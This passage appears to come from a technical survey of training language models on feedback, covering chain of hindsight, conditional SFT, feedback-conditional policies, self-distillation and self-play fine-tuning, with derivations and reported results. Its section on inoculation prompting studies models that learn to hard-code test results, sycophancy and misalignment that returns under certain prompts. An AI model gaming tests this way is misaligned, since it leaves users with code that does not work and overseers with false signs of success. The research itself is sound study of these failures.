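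On 12 reasoning tasks, this method outperformed PPO by 11.2% on average, and a method that imitates only the correct answers by 32.6%. The second comparison is a more direct test of whether filtering wastes information, since both methods check answers for correctness and differ mainly in whether they also learn from the failures. However, the two additional loss terms could also explain some of the gain.

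Researchers still relabel failures where successes are rare. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that understands images and text looks at a robot's failed attempt and judges which instruction the robot actually carried out. *AgentHER* (2026) similarly relabels the failures of software agents, using one language model to write a user request that the failed attempt would have satisfied and a second to check that request against the record of the attempt. The check matters because a wrong label would train the agent to do the wrong thing when given that request.

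### Asking for a high score

CoH also draws on the idea of giving a model the score first and training it to produce behaviour that earns it. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) represented games and the movements of simulated robots as sequences of three repeating items: the total reward still to come, the current state, and the action taken. They trained a GPT-style network to predict the actions. To use it, they entered the total they wanted, let the network choose an action, subtracted the resulting reward from the total, and repeated the process. One of their networks, trained only on random walks through a graph, found the shortest paths when given the highest scores as targets.

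Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied a simple version of this to pretraining. They scored each sentence of the training text with a toxicity classifier, put a "good" marker before acceptable sentences and a "bad" marker before the others, and trained a model of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. When the model generated text after the "good" marker, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, which may exaggerate the improvement. Introducing the markers only during fine-tuning, on up to 1.6 billion tokens, reduced toxicity much less than using them from the start.

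Used in fine-tuning, the same technique is called conditional SFT. The model trains on chosen and rejected answers alike, each with a label in front, and the user supplies the favourable label. Liu and colleagues treat both the method of Korbak and colleagues and hindsight instruction relabeling as chains of hindsight with a length of one. (The roboticist Pieter Abbeel is an author of *Hindsight Experience Replay*, *Decision Transformer*, the paper on instruction relabeling and the paper on CoH.)

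We can work out what conditional SFT would learn if it fitted its data perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x, given the label "good", is

P(y | x, good) = P(y | x) × P(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

where P(y | x) is how often the answer occurs in the training data. This has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF. The data take the place of the reference policy, the reward is the log of the chance that people call the answer good, and β is 1. Suppose that answers A and B make up 80% and 20% of the data, and that people call A good 27% of the time and B good 73% of the time. The products are 0.216 and 0.146, so after the label "good" the model should give A about 60% and B about 40%. Most of its answers would still be the worse one. An RLHF developer could lower β to favour B more strongly, but conditional SFT has no such setting. If the feedback consists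 of scores, the developer can get a similar effect by raising the threshold for "good". With preference pairs there is no threshold to raise.

P(y | x, good) is also the distribution of the answers that remain after a developer discards everything labelled bad. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, conditional SFT would therefore produce the same model as SFT on the chosen answers, and the rejected answers would contribute nothing. They can help only when data are limited, by teaching the model things about language or the task that carry over to good answers.

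Chen and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction. They compared Decision Transformer with a network that imitated only the best-scoring part of the data. On simulated robot tasks, where data were plentiful, imitating the best 10% scored an average of 56.7 and Decision Transformer 56.1. On Atari games, they used only 1% of the available recordings, and imitating the best 10% did badly. In Breakout, it scored 28.5 and Decision Transformer scored 267.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Imitating all the recordings, good and bad, scored 138.9, so much of the gain came from having more examples. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, filtering out the bad text gave the best adherence to a Python style guide, but across their three tasks the markers gave the best balance between avoiding bad text and staying close to the output of a much larger model.

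### The chain

CoH differs from conditional SFT in putting at least two answers in the same text. A training sequence made from the two answers about the South African president might read:

> Who is the South African president? Bad: Jacob Zuma. Good: Cyril Ramaphosa, though political positions can change.

The developer generates such sequences with a script, which picks a random template for each pair and fills in the two answers according to the rating. Some templates use single words, as above, while others use phrases such as "a good summary is" and "a worse summary is", or "you are a helpful assistant" and "you are an unhelpful assistant". Templates also differ in which answer comes first. In the paper's list, three templates attach the favourable label to the rejected answer, as in "bad: {positive} good: {negative}". These are probably mistakes, since a model trained on them would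 learn the reverse of what people wanted.

The model then trains on the sequence with the usual loss, applied only to the tokens of the answers. In the example, these are "Jacob Zuma" and the sentence about Ramaphosa. The question and the labels serve as context, and Liu and colleagues say that applying the loss to them as well makes the model generate worse text.

The two answers in a pair are often very similar, so the model could lower its loss on the second by copying from the first. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly mask 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens, so the model cannot see them when it predicts the next one. Fine-tuning could also damage the model's general command of language, so they add the ordinary pretraining loss on the Pile, a large public collection of text, using batches of 2,048 pretraining examples alongside 512 feedback examples.

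Once the model is trained, the developer adds "Good" after the user's question, and the model continues with an answer. The extra computation is mainly in training, because sequences with several labeled answers are longer than those with one.

### What the contrast can teach

The best reason to show both answers together is that the labels are relative. People choose the better of two answers, which may still be poor, and the same answer can be better than one alternative and worse than another. Conditional SFT could therefore label it "good" in one example and "bad" in the next, without including the alternatives that explain the difference. A chain includes both answers, so the model can use what was wrong with the worse one to help predict the better one. Learning to do this across thousands of pairs may teach it which differences people care about.

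When someone uses the model, however, there is no rival answer in the context. The label "Good" comes straight after the question, so the model writes the first answer in a chain. A model that predicts from left to right can't take later text into account, so the ideal probabilities for a first answer are the same as in conditional SFT. What the model learned about second answers can help only if it carries over to first answers through shared weights. That is plausible, but only experiments can show how much carries over.

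Which tokens the loss covers also matters, and the paper describes this in two different ways. Its formula counts the tokens of every answer, but its description of training averages the loss over the last answer only. In the second case, the model would never be trained to write a good answer without an earlier answer in its context, even though that is what users ask it to do.

Liu and colleagues did test one use that matches the training more closely. They asked models for a summary, then twice more for an improved version of the previous one. The CoH model's summaries got better on the second and third attempts, while the RLHF model wrote a good first summary but did not improve on it.

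CoH also trains the model to write bad answers. The loss raises the probability of "Jacob Zuma" after the label "Bad", and only the label distinguishes this from ordinary imitation of a mistake. If the model attends too little to the label, some of the bad behaviour will appear in its normal answers. DPO and unlikelihood training avoid this risk because neither trains the model to imitate the rejected answer.

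### Tests on summaries and dialogue

Liu and colleagues trained two then-current model families, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT. They combined three sets of human comparisons: 19,578 pairs of answers to questions from OpenAI's WebGPT project, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH), and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. For the RLHF baseline, they used PPO and tuned it themselves.

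In the main evaluation, 75 hired raters saw an output from CoH next to one from another method and picked the better one or declared a tie. They judged summaries of Reddit posts for accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the averages over these criteria.

| CoH against | Summaries: CoH wins | Rival wins | Ties | Dialogue: CoH wins | Rival wins | Ties |
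|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 57.5% | 19.9% | 22.6% | 49.5% | 15.2% | 35.3% |
| SFT | 44.0% | 28.2% | 27.9% | 39.4% | 19.1% | 41.5% |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% | 36.8% | 22.1% | 41.0% |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 56.0% | 13.9% | 30.0% |
| RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% | 36.9% | 23.4% | 39.8% |

CoH won about 60% of its non-tied comparisons with RLHF on both tasks. Its lead was larger on harmlessness (40.3% to 20.9%) than on helpfulness (33.4% to 25.8%). CoH also beat conditional SFT, which suggests that something learned from the contrast carries over to first answers.

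The table gives some reason to doubt the RLHF baseline. Conditional SFT did about as well against CoH as RLHF did, slightly better on summaries and slightly worse on dialogue. Either conditional SFT is nearly as good as RLHF, which later tests do not support, or this PPO run was weak. Liu and colleagues did not compare CoH with DPO, which was published later that year.

The dialogue evaluation was also artificial. Live conversations would have cost too much, so the researchers took existing conversations that people had liked and replaced each assistant reply with one from the model being tested. The user's next message still responded to the original reply.

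The automatic tests are less informative. For summaries, CoH had the highest ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. For dialogue, CoH was the most accurate at identifying which of two dialogues people had preferred. But this test measures classification, and a model may recognize the better of two replies without being able to write one as good. CoH also trains on labelled pairs, so its training closely resembles the test.

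CoH did slightly worse than SFT on the smaller models and pulled ahead only as the models grew, which makes sense if the method depends on a model's ability to read and compare texts. Liu and colleagues also checked whether CoH harmed the model's other abilities. On a set of standard language tasks without examples in the prompt, GPT-J averaged 40.6% before fine-tuning, 40.5% after SFT and 41.0% after CoH, so neither method changed the average much.

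Another experiment compared CoH with SFT on better data. The SFT model, Koala, was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. CoH, trained on the public comparisons of weaker models' answers, did about as well as Koala in human ratings, while SFT and conditional SFT on the same public data did much worse. Combining CoH with Koala's data did better than Koala alone. A developer who has good demonstrations can therefore still benefit from comparisons, at least among models of that generation.

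### How much the words add

Liu and colleagues claim that CoH can learn from any form of feedback, which would be its main advantage over methods that need pairs or scores. Their experiments do not test this, because all the feedback consisted of ratings that a script had turned into phrases. "A good summary is" conveys no more about a particular summary than a label of 1 does, and the feedback never identifies a specific fault, such as leaving out the ending. The phrases could still help, because the model has already learned what "helpful" and "unbiased" mean during pretraining and might need fewer examples to learn the distinction.

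They measured this benefit by training a second version that used only the labels "Good" and "Bad". Raters compared summaries from the two versions and preferred the one trained with fuller phrases 15.1% of the time and the simpler one 10.6%, with ties in the other 74.3%. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 14.1% and 11.6%. Both pairs add up to 100% with the same 74.3% of ties, so the totals can't be used to tell which pair is right.

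The simpler version also beat RLHF, by 42.4% to 32.1%. Most of CoH's lead over RLHF therefore came from labelled answers in sequence, and little from language. Feedback in a person's own words might add more, since it contains information that a rating lacks, but this study did not test that.

### Independent comparisons

CoH has done much worse in other researchers' tests. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, trained LLaMA-7B on the HH dialogues with several methods and scored the answers with a reward model that was not used in training. CoH scored 45.0, behind SFT at 48.8, RLHF at 48.9 and DPO at 52.8. The untuned model scored 38.9. When Song and colleagues added answers from ChatGPT to the training data, every method improved, but CoH was still last among the trained models at 55.6, compared with 58.7 for RLHF and 64.1 for DPO.

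CoH did worst on the harmlessness data, where Liu and colleagues had found its largest lead over RLHF. It scored 45.5, below even the untuned LLaMA at 51.2, possibly because the rejected answers, many of them harmful, had influenced the model's behaviour. However, among the methods trained on the original pairs, CoH's answers shared the most words with the reference answers, as one would expect from a method that imitates text. The verdict on CoH therefore depends heavily on the measure. Song and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which ranked first, and a reward model is a less reliable judge than the people Liu and colleagues hired.

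Ethayarajh and colleagues tested conditional SFT, the chain of length one, on seven models with between 1.4 billion and 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the target answers that SFT would have used. Conditional SFT never did better than DPO or offline PPO, and the gap was statistically significant only for models of 13 billion parameters or more. Only DPO and offline PPO made the two largest Llama models' answers as good as the target answers. Conditional SFT thus fell clearly behind only in larger models, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that CoH improved with size. The two findings are compatible if larger models benefit specifically from the second answer in the chain, but none of these studies compared CoH itself with DPO at 13 billion parameters or above.

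The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023), which tested single-step hindsight training with written critiques in place of labels. The starting model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, beat an older OpenAI model in 81.1% of comparisons. After hindsight training on 1,317 examples, it won only 36.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to using unsatisfactory answers as training targets, and their other baselines support this explanation. Training the model to write the original answer and then its critique also did badly, at 33.2%. Two methods that trained it to prefer or imitate corrected answers stayed near the starting point, at 83.2% and 79.3%.

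On a summarization task, however, the same hindsight training brought the chat model's summaries much closer to the reference summaries, raising one overlap score from 29.2 to 41.0. The model had to learn a format for this task, and it could do so even from flawed summaries. A model that already writes good answers has less to gain from examples of worse ones, and it has to rely on a few words of feedback to distinguish them from its own.

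## Later methods that train on written feedback

Chain of hindsight trained models on ratings that a script had turned into phrases. Later methods instead use critiques from a person, a language model or a compiler that describe what is right or wrong with a particular answer. These critiques can include details that a score leaves out. For example, an answer that is correct but redundant and one that is compact but full of typos could both receive a reward of 0.8, though they need different corrections.

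Tayal, Sharma and colleagues survey training methods in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and arrange them by how much of the critic's wording reaches the model. DPO and RLHF are at one end, because they reduce a judgment to a preference. Feedback-conditional training is at the other end, because the model learns to produce answers given the full text of the feedback those answers received. The researchers warn that such a model may learn to follow incorrect critiques. They also note that no theory yet predicts when written feedback will produce a better policy than a score, so the case for written feedback rests on experiments.

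### The feedback-conditional policy

The example closest to chain of hindsight comes from Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. In the offline stage of their method, a reference policy writes an answer y to a prompt x, and a critic writes feedback f on it. The model then trains on the answer with the ordinary next-token loss, with the feedback placed before the prompt. It therefore learns to write the answer that earned a given critique. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, its distribution would be

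P(y | x, f) = π_ref(y | x) × P(f | x, y) / P(f | x)

This is the formula for conditional SFT, except that any comment f, such as "correct, but with superfluous code", can replace the label "good". The result is a posterior, which adjusts the answer's prior probability for how likely the critic is to write f about that answer.

As with conditional SFT, this posterior matches the best RLHF policy with β at 1, here for a reward of log P(f | x, y). Developers cannot optimize that reward directly because they can only collect samples of what critics write, not compute the probability that a critic would write the exact feedback f. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by minimizing the KL divergence from the posterior to the model instead of from the model to the posterior. This reversed objective needs only sampled answers and their critiques, and it reduces to the next-token loss.

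In the online stage, the developer draws a favourable critique from a pool and the model writes an answer conditioned on it. The critic then critiques that answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with the new critique. For example, if the model was prompted with "accurate and clear" but wrote a muddled answer, the critic calls it muddled, so the model does not train on that answer paired with praise.

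The online stage also makes up for conditional SFT's lack of an equivalent to lowering β. In the earlier example, where people praise answer A 27% of the time and answer B 73%, offline training leaves B at about 40%. The first online round multiplies the new probability of each answer by its chance of praise again, which raises B to 65%, and a second round raises it to 83%. If there were only one wording of praise and the model fitted the data perfectly in every round, n online rounds would have the same effect as setting β to 1/(n + 1).

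Luo and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the critiques and gave the scores that GRPO used as rewards, so the experiment compares written and numerical feedback from the same model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
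|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| SFT on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| SFT on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In offline training, using critiques of wrong answers had no visible benefit over discarding those answers. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from the online stage, after which the method matched GRPO. That result depends on the settings. Accuracy in mathematics was 35.3% with one update per batch of new answers and 38.7% with four. With one update, replacing the critiques with comments in the style of casual users lowered accuracy to 32.8%.

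The experiment also relied on scores more than the paper's title suggests. Luo and colleagues chose one right and one wrong answer for each offline problem, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques belonged in the favourable pool. Mathematics answers can usually be checked exactly, so GRPO might have done better with an exact checker than with those scores.

The model learned to use the feedback. On the MATH500 problem set, the offline model scored 68.5% after a favourable critique and 17.1% after one describing the answer as incoherent and incomplete. The base model scored 63.8%. When the critique mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after the favourable critique.

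Repeated conditioning can also reinforce the wrong quality. When the feedback pool included praise for conciseness, answers became shorter each round and training became unstable. Short answers earned more of this praise, and training on them made the next answers even shorter. Removing comments about length from the pool solved the problem, and answers then grew longer as training continued.

### A model as its own teacher

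Hübotter and colleagues use feedback to work out which parts of an answer were wrong. A language model can often identify its mistake once an error message is in its prompt, and their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), relies on this ability. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In SDPO both are the same model, but only the teacher's prompt includes the feedback.

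The student first answers a question, and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message. The teacher then computes its next-token probabilities at every position of the answer the student has already written. It doesn't write an answer of its own. The loss is

Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. The optimizer treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the other way round. After training, the model should write what it would have written with the feedback, without needing to see it.

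In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the model gives nearly the same probabilities to most of the answer, but lower ones to the part that sets the end of the range. Suppose the probability of one token there falls from 0.9 to 0.1. SDPO gives each possible token an advantage equal to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, here log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage, including those in the function's correct first line.

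Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

The error messages produced only part of this gain. If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher's prompt also included that solution. In shorter runs, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Adding the messages to the solutions therefore raised the score by almost six points, but the messages alone did no better than GRPO's simple rewards.

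SDPO can also run without written feedback, using successful attempts as the only hint. On science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. About two-thirds of this gain came from Olmo3-7B in chemistry, where it scored 80.0% after SDPO and 56.7% after GRPO. GRPO did better in biology with both models tested.

SDPO needs a model that can use feedback in its prompt. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The teacher also has to change more slowly than the student. When both used the latest weights, training eventually diverged, and the best score before that was 36.1%. The score reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the starting weights and 50.6% with one that stayed close to them.

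The form of the feedback also matters, and there is strong evidence that a critique can teach a model more than a correct answer can. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) had a separate, frozen critic comment on a model's reasoning step by step. Self-distillation from these comments beat GRPO by 16.11 points and self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.27 points. A reference solution nearly always uses different wording from the model's and may take another route, so it pushes the model to change even its correct steps, while a comment on one step mostly affects that step.

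### Feedback as a goal or as information

Hübotter and colleagues object that chain of hindsight and the feedback-conditional policy treat feedback as a goal. These methods relabel each attempt as a successful way to earn the feedback it got. SDPO instead uses feedback as information that helps determine whether the attempt achieved the user's goal.

The difference matters most for failed attempts. If a program crashes because line 73 divides by zero, a feedback-conditional policy trains on the whole program with the error message in front, and so becomes more likely to write that program when prompted with that error. This loss doesn't identify line 73 as the fault or directly make the program less likely under an ordinary prompt. The model may learn something about programming that carries over to prompts with praise, but only indirectly. SDPO lowers the probability of the faulty tokens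 under the ordinary prompt, which is the one people will use.

The model can then learn from failed attempts before any attempt has succeeded. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero, because none is better than the average. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine programming problems on which 64 attempts by the untrained model almost never included a success, and ran SDPO on each problem separately. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation with the feedback in the prompt. On most of their hard problems, the teacher could not write a correct program at the start even with the feedback, but its changes to individual tokens still improved the student.

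*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies the same idea to software agents. The teacher's prompt includes what happened after an agent took an action, and the teacher rescores that action. Hindsight here means judging a past action by its consequences, whereas hindsight experience replay changes the goal to fit the action.

The objection accurately describes the losses, but it doesn't show that treating feedback as a goal works worse in practice. A feedback-conditional policy doesn't have to diagnose the fault, so it may suit weaker models or vague comments. SDPO depends on that diagnosis, so a misleading critique would make it change correct tokens. Neither group compared the two methods directly. Luo and colleagues tested theirs on mathematics, Hübotter and colleagues tested theirs mainly on programming and science, and the two groups used different models.

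### How much of this is still supervised learning

The offline stage of the feedback-conditional policy is entirely supervised, since it fits a fixed set of answers with the next-token loss. The online stage uses the same loss, but on answers that the model has recently written. Luo and colleagues point out that this amounts to a policy gradient in which every answer has an advantage of 1. The online stage therefore has no reward to maximize, but like reinforcement learning, it repeatedly generates answers and has them judged.

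SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning, although distillation is usually supervised. It needs new answers from the current model at every step, and its gradient is a policy gradient with the teacher's advantages in place of GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a supervised version, in which the teacher wrote new answers and the student trained on the successful ones. It scored 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above GRPO but six points below SDPO, and needed twice as many generated answers.

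*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to prefer the student's own answers to new ones by the teacher, which is that the feedback describes what the student wrote. In its experiments, the student could also write the feedback. At the best learning rates, this taught a new task about as well as the best SFT run, and the student kept its earlier abilities.

Other methods use written feedback alongside a reward. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, DITTO, to imitate people such as students, characters in novels and users of a chatbot. A language model judges each answer and writes a critique, the model writes an improved answer with the critique in its prompt, and GRPO trains the model on both answers according to their scores. This requires generating a second answer for every first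 one. Across ten tasks, the average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 after ordinary GRPO and 0.726 for DITTO, which beat GRPO on eight of the ten. Written feedback is especially useful for such tasks because a score of 0.6 doesn't show whether a simulated customer was too polite or too predictable.

The largest gains from written feedback in 2026 thus come mostly from methods that add it to reinforcement learning. These gains support the claim that training on scores alone wastes information, but they are weaker evidence that a developer can do without sampling from the current model.

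### Requesting the behaviour one doesn't want

Inoculation prompting returns to plain SFT and reverses the conditioning used in chain of hindsight. Suppose some solutions in a set of programming examples pass the one visible test by hard-coding its result. The developer adds an instruction requesting this behaviour to the training prompts, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) each proposed the method in October 2025, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

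*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested inoculation on hard-coded solutions with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model hard-coded its answers to 96.3% of new problems. With inoculation, the rate fell to 4.9%, and the model solved 65.4% of the problems correctly.

Some of that improvement came from a small set of clean examples, which Africa and Holmes included under ordinary prompts. This stratified version of the method comes from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026), which found that it worked better than giving every example the inoculation prompt, including the clean ones. The model apparently benefits from seeing what to do when nobody requests the bad behaviour.

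Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to how surprising the training answers are. Suppose a model gives a hard-coded solution a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary prompt and 0.5 when the prompt requests one. The loss is 4.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so training has much less to change when the prompt includes the request. Because the request already makes the answer likely, the model is less likely to learn to hard-code solutions under every prompt.

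Two kinds of experiment support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally prevented it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the starting model did not follow the instructions at all. Tan and colleagues taught a model to associate "You are Bob" with answers in Spanish, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capital letters with that prompt. The prompt kept the model from adopting Spanish in general about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. A similar test with "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

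Chain of hindsight, the feedback-conditional policy and inoculation prompting all train a model on bad answers, and use text in the prompt to keep those answers separate from the model's normal behaviour. The first two need each answer to be judged, and they add praise to the prompt when the model is used. Inoculation prompting needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour, so the developer must know about that behaviour in advance, and it adds nothing to the prompt when the model is used.

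They also share a weakness, which is that prompts can still elicit the bad behaviour. When Africa and Holmes put the inoculation prompt or a close variant before new problems, the inoculated model hard-coded 75.6% of its answers, compared with 31.5% before any fine-tuning. Training had made it much better at hard-coding when prompted to do so. Similarly, anyone who can write the critique given to a feedback-conditional policy can lower its accuracy to 17.1%.

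*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that behaved badly on unrelated subjects after training on narrow examples of bad conduct, such as insecure code. Inoculation prevented this in standard tests, but the bad behaviour returned when a prompt was similar in form to the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers or including reasoning in the examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that best revived a behaviour put the model in an internal state similar to the one in training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording.

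The weakness matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes propose replacing the English request with a new token, which the developer deletes from the vocabulary before release so that nobody can type it. With this change, the English request made the Qwen model hard-code 29.7% of its answers, about the same as before fine-tuning. However, the token barely reduced sycophancy. The model still agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% without inoculation.

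## Learning against one's own outputs: self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) doesn't require a person, model or program to judge each answer, as feedback-conditional training does. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed it for developers who have already used their demonstrations for SFT and can't get further labels. They argued that SFT leaves some of the information in the demonstrations unused, and that a model can extract it by learning to tell the demonstrations from its own answers.

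One example in the SPIN paper is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration opens with a disclaimer about having no current data, then names buses as historically the most popular choice. A model already fine-tuned on the same dataset with SFT answered that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up. The SFT loss covers only the tokens of the demonstration, so it doesn't directly penalise the model's answer. SPIN compares the two answers during training. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer opened with a similar disclaimer and contained no percentages.

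SPIN needs no additional annotation, preference labels or judge, but it does need demonstrations, which the model is trained to match. The common description of SPIN as a way for a model to improve itself without human data is therefore only partly right. In the main experiment, the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues that its creators generated with OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues describe the task as telling the model's answers from human ones, but the "human" answer in the Southampton example came from a chatbot, as the disclaimer suggests. Their 7-billion-parameter model was in effect learning to imitate a stronger model.

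### Two players, one network

SPIN takes the form of a game. The main player tries to distinguish demonstrations from answers written by the previous version of the model. The opponent tries to write answers that pass for demonstrations. Let y be the demonstration for a prompt x, π_t the model after t rounds, and y′ an answer sampled from π_t.

The main player is a function f(x, y) that should be high for demonstrations and low for the model's answers. One could train it to maximize the average of f(x, y) − f(x, y′), but this quantity has no upper limit, and the optimizer could go on lowering the score of y′ forever. Chen and colleagues therefore minimize a logistic loss on the difference:

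ℓ( f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

This is the same as −log σ(z), the loss that trains a reward model. It falls from 0.69 to 0.13 as the gap in scores grows from 0 to 2. Widening the gap further can lower the loss by only another 0.13, so the optimizer gains little from extreme scores.

The opponent then looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[ f(x, y) ] − λ × KL( π ‖ π_t )

where the average is over answers that π produces. This is the RLHF objective, with f as the reward, the previous version of the model as the reference policy, and λ in the role of β. Its solution has the same form as the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO:

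π(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) × exp( f(x, y) / λ )

The sign ∝ means that the two sides are equal up to a factor that depends only on the prompt.

There may be no setting of the language model's weights that produces exactly this distribution. To get around this, Chen and colleagues allow only main players of the form

f(x, y) = λ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )

where π_θ is a language model with trainable weights θ. With this choice, exp(f/λ) equals π_θ/π_t, the two copies of π_t cancel, and the best opponent is π_θ itself. Training the main player thus produces the next opponent as well, and the developer only has to copy the weights. The two steps reduce to a single loss:

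−log σ( λ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − λ log( π_θ(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ) )

In each round, the current model writes one answer to every prompt in the demonstration set. The developer freezes a copy of that model as the reference, trains the model on the pairs with this loss, and uses the trained model to write the answers for the next round.

### A label that records where an answer came from

The combined loss is the DPO loss, with the demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the two losses identical in *NeMo-Aligner*, which describes NVIDIA's training software. Their implementation of SPIN runs DPO training in rounds and updates the reference policy after each round.

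Chen and colleagues nevertheless call the methods fundamentally different, for three reasons. DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model and fits the preferences in one pass, whereas SPIN trains the model to match the distribution of the demonstrations and naturally proceeds in rounds. SPIN also needs only the SFT data rather than the preference pairs that DPO requires. SPIN works in principle with any convex, decreasing loss, such as the hinge loss, and resembles DPO only when the loss is logistic.

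The third reason has little practical weight, since their experiments used the logistic loss. The first is more interesting, because it means that SPIN doesn't depend on any assumption about how people choose between answers. If demonstrations follow a distribution π_data, the main player that minimizes the logistic loss is

f(x, y) = log( π_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )

plus any amount that depends only on the prompt. This is a fact about telling two sources apart, and it holds whether or not human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

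The difference in data also changes what the labels mean. In DPO, the "chosen" answer is the one someone judged better, while in SPIN it is only the one that came from the demonstration set. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which adapts SPIN to spreadsheet formulas, gives an example in which this penalizes a correct answer. If the demonstration is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, SPIN trains the model to avoid its own formula, even though both give the same result. SPIN also trains the model to avoid its own answer when that answer is better than the demonstration.

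### What the theorems establish

Chen and colleagues proved two theorems about this process. Theorem 5.2 concerns where training can stop. It assumes that the loss ℓ is convex and never increases, that its slope at zero is negative, and that some setting of the weights reproduces π_data exactly. If π_t equals π_data, keeping the current weights minimizes the loss for any λ. If π_t differs from π_data, other weights give a lower loss for some λ, so training can still make progress.

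The proof of the first part uses symmetry. When the model matches the data, demonstrations and samples come from the same distribution, so any gap in score is as likely as its opposite. Because the loss is convex, its average over a gap and its opposite is at least the loss at zero. The current weights attain this lower bound because they make every log-ratio zero. For the second part, if the new model is π_data, the loss begins to fall as λ rises from zero, at a rate proportional to KL(π_data ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_data), which is positive whenever the distributions differ.

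The theorem does not show that the process reaches π_data from wherever it starts. Theorem 5.4 makes it possible to check this, because it describes a whole round. It assumes the logistic loss, training that finds the exact minimum, and a model that can represent the result. The next version of the model is then

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) × ( π_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^(1/λ)

The correction raises the probability of answers that the model gives too rarely and lowers the probability of answers that it gives too often. The exponent sets the size of the correction.

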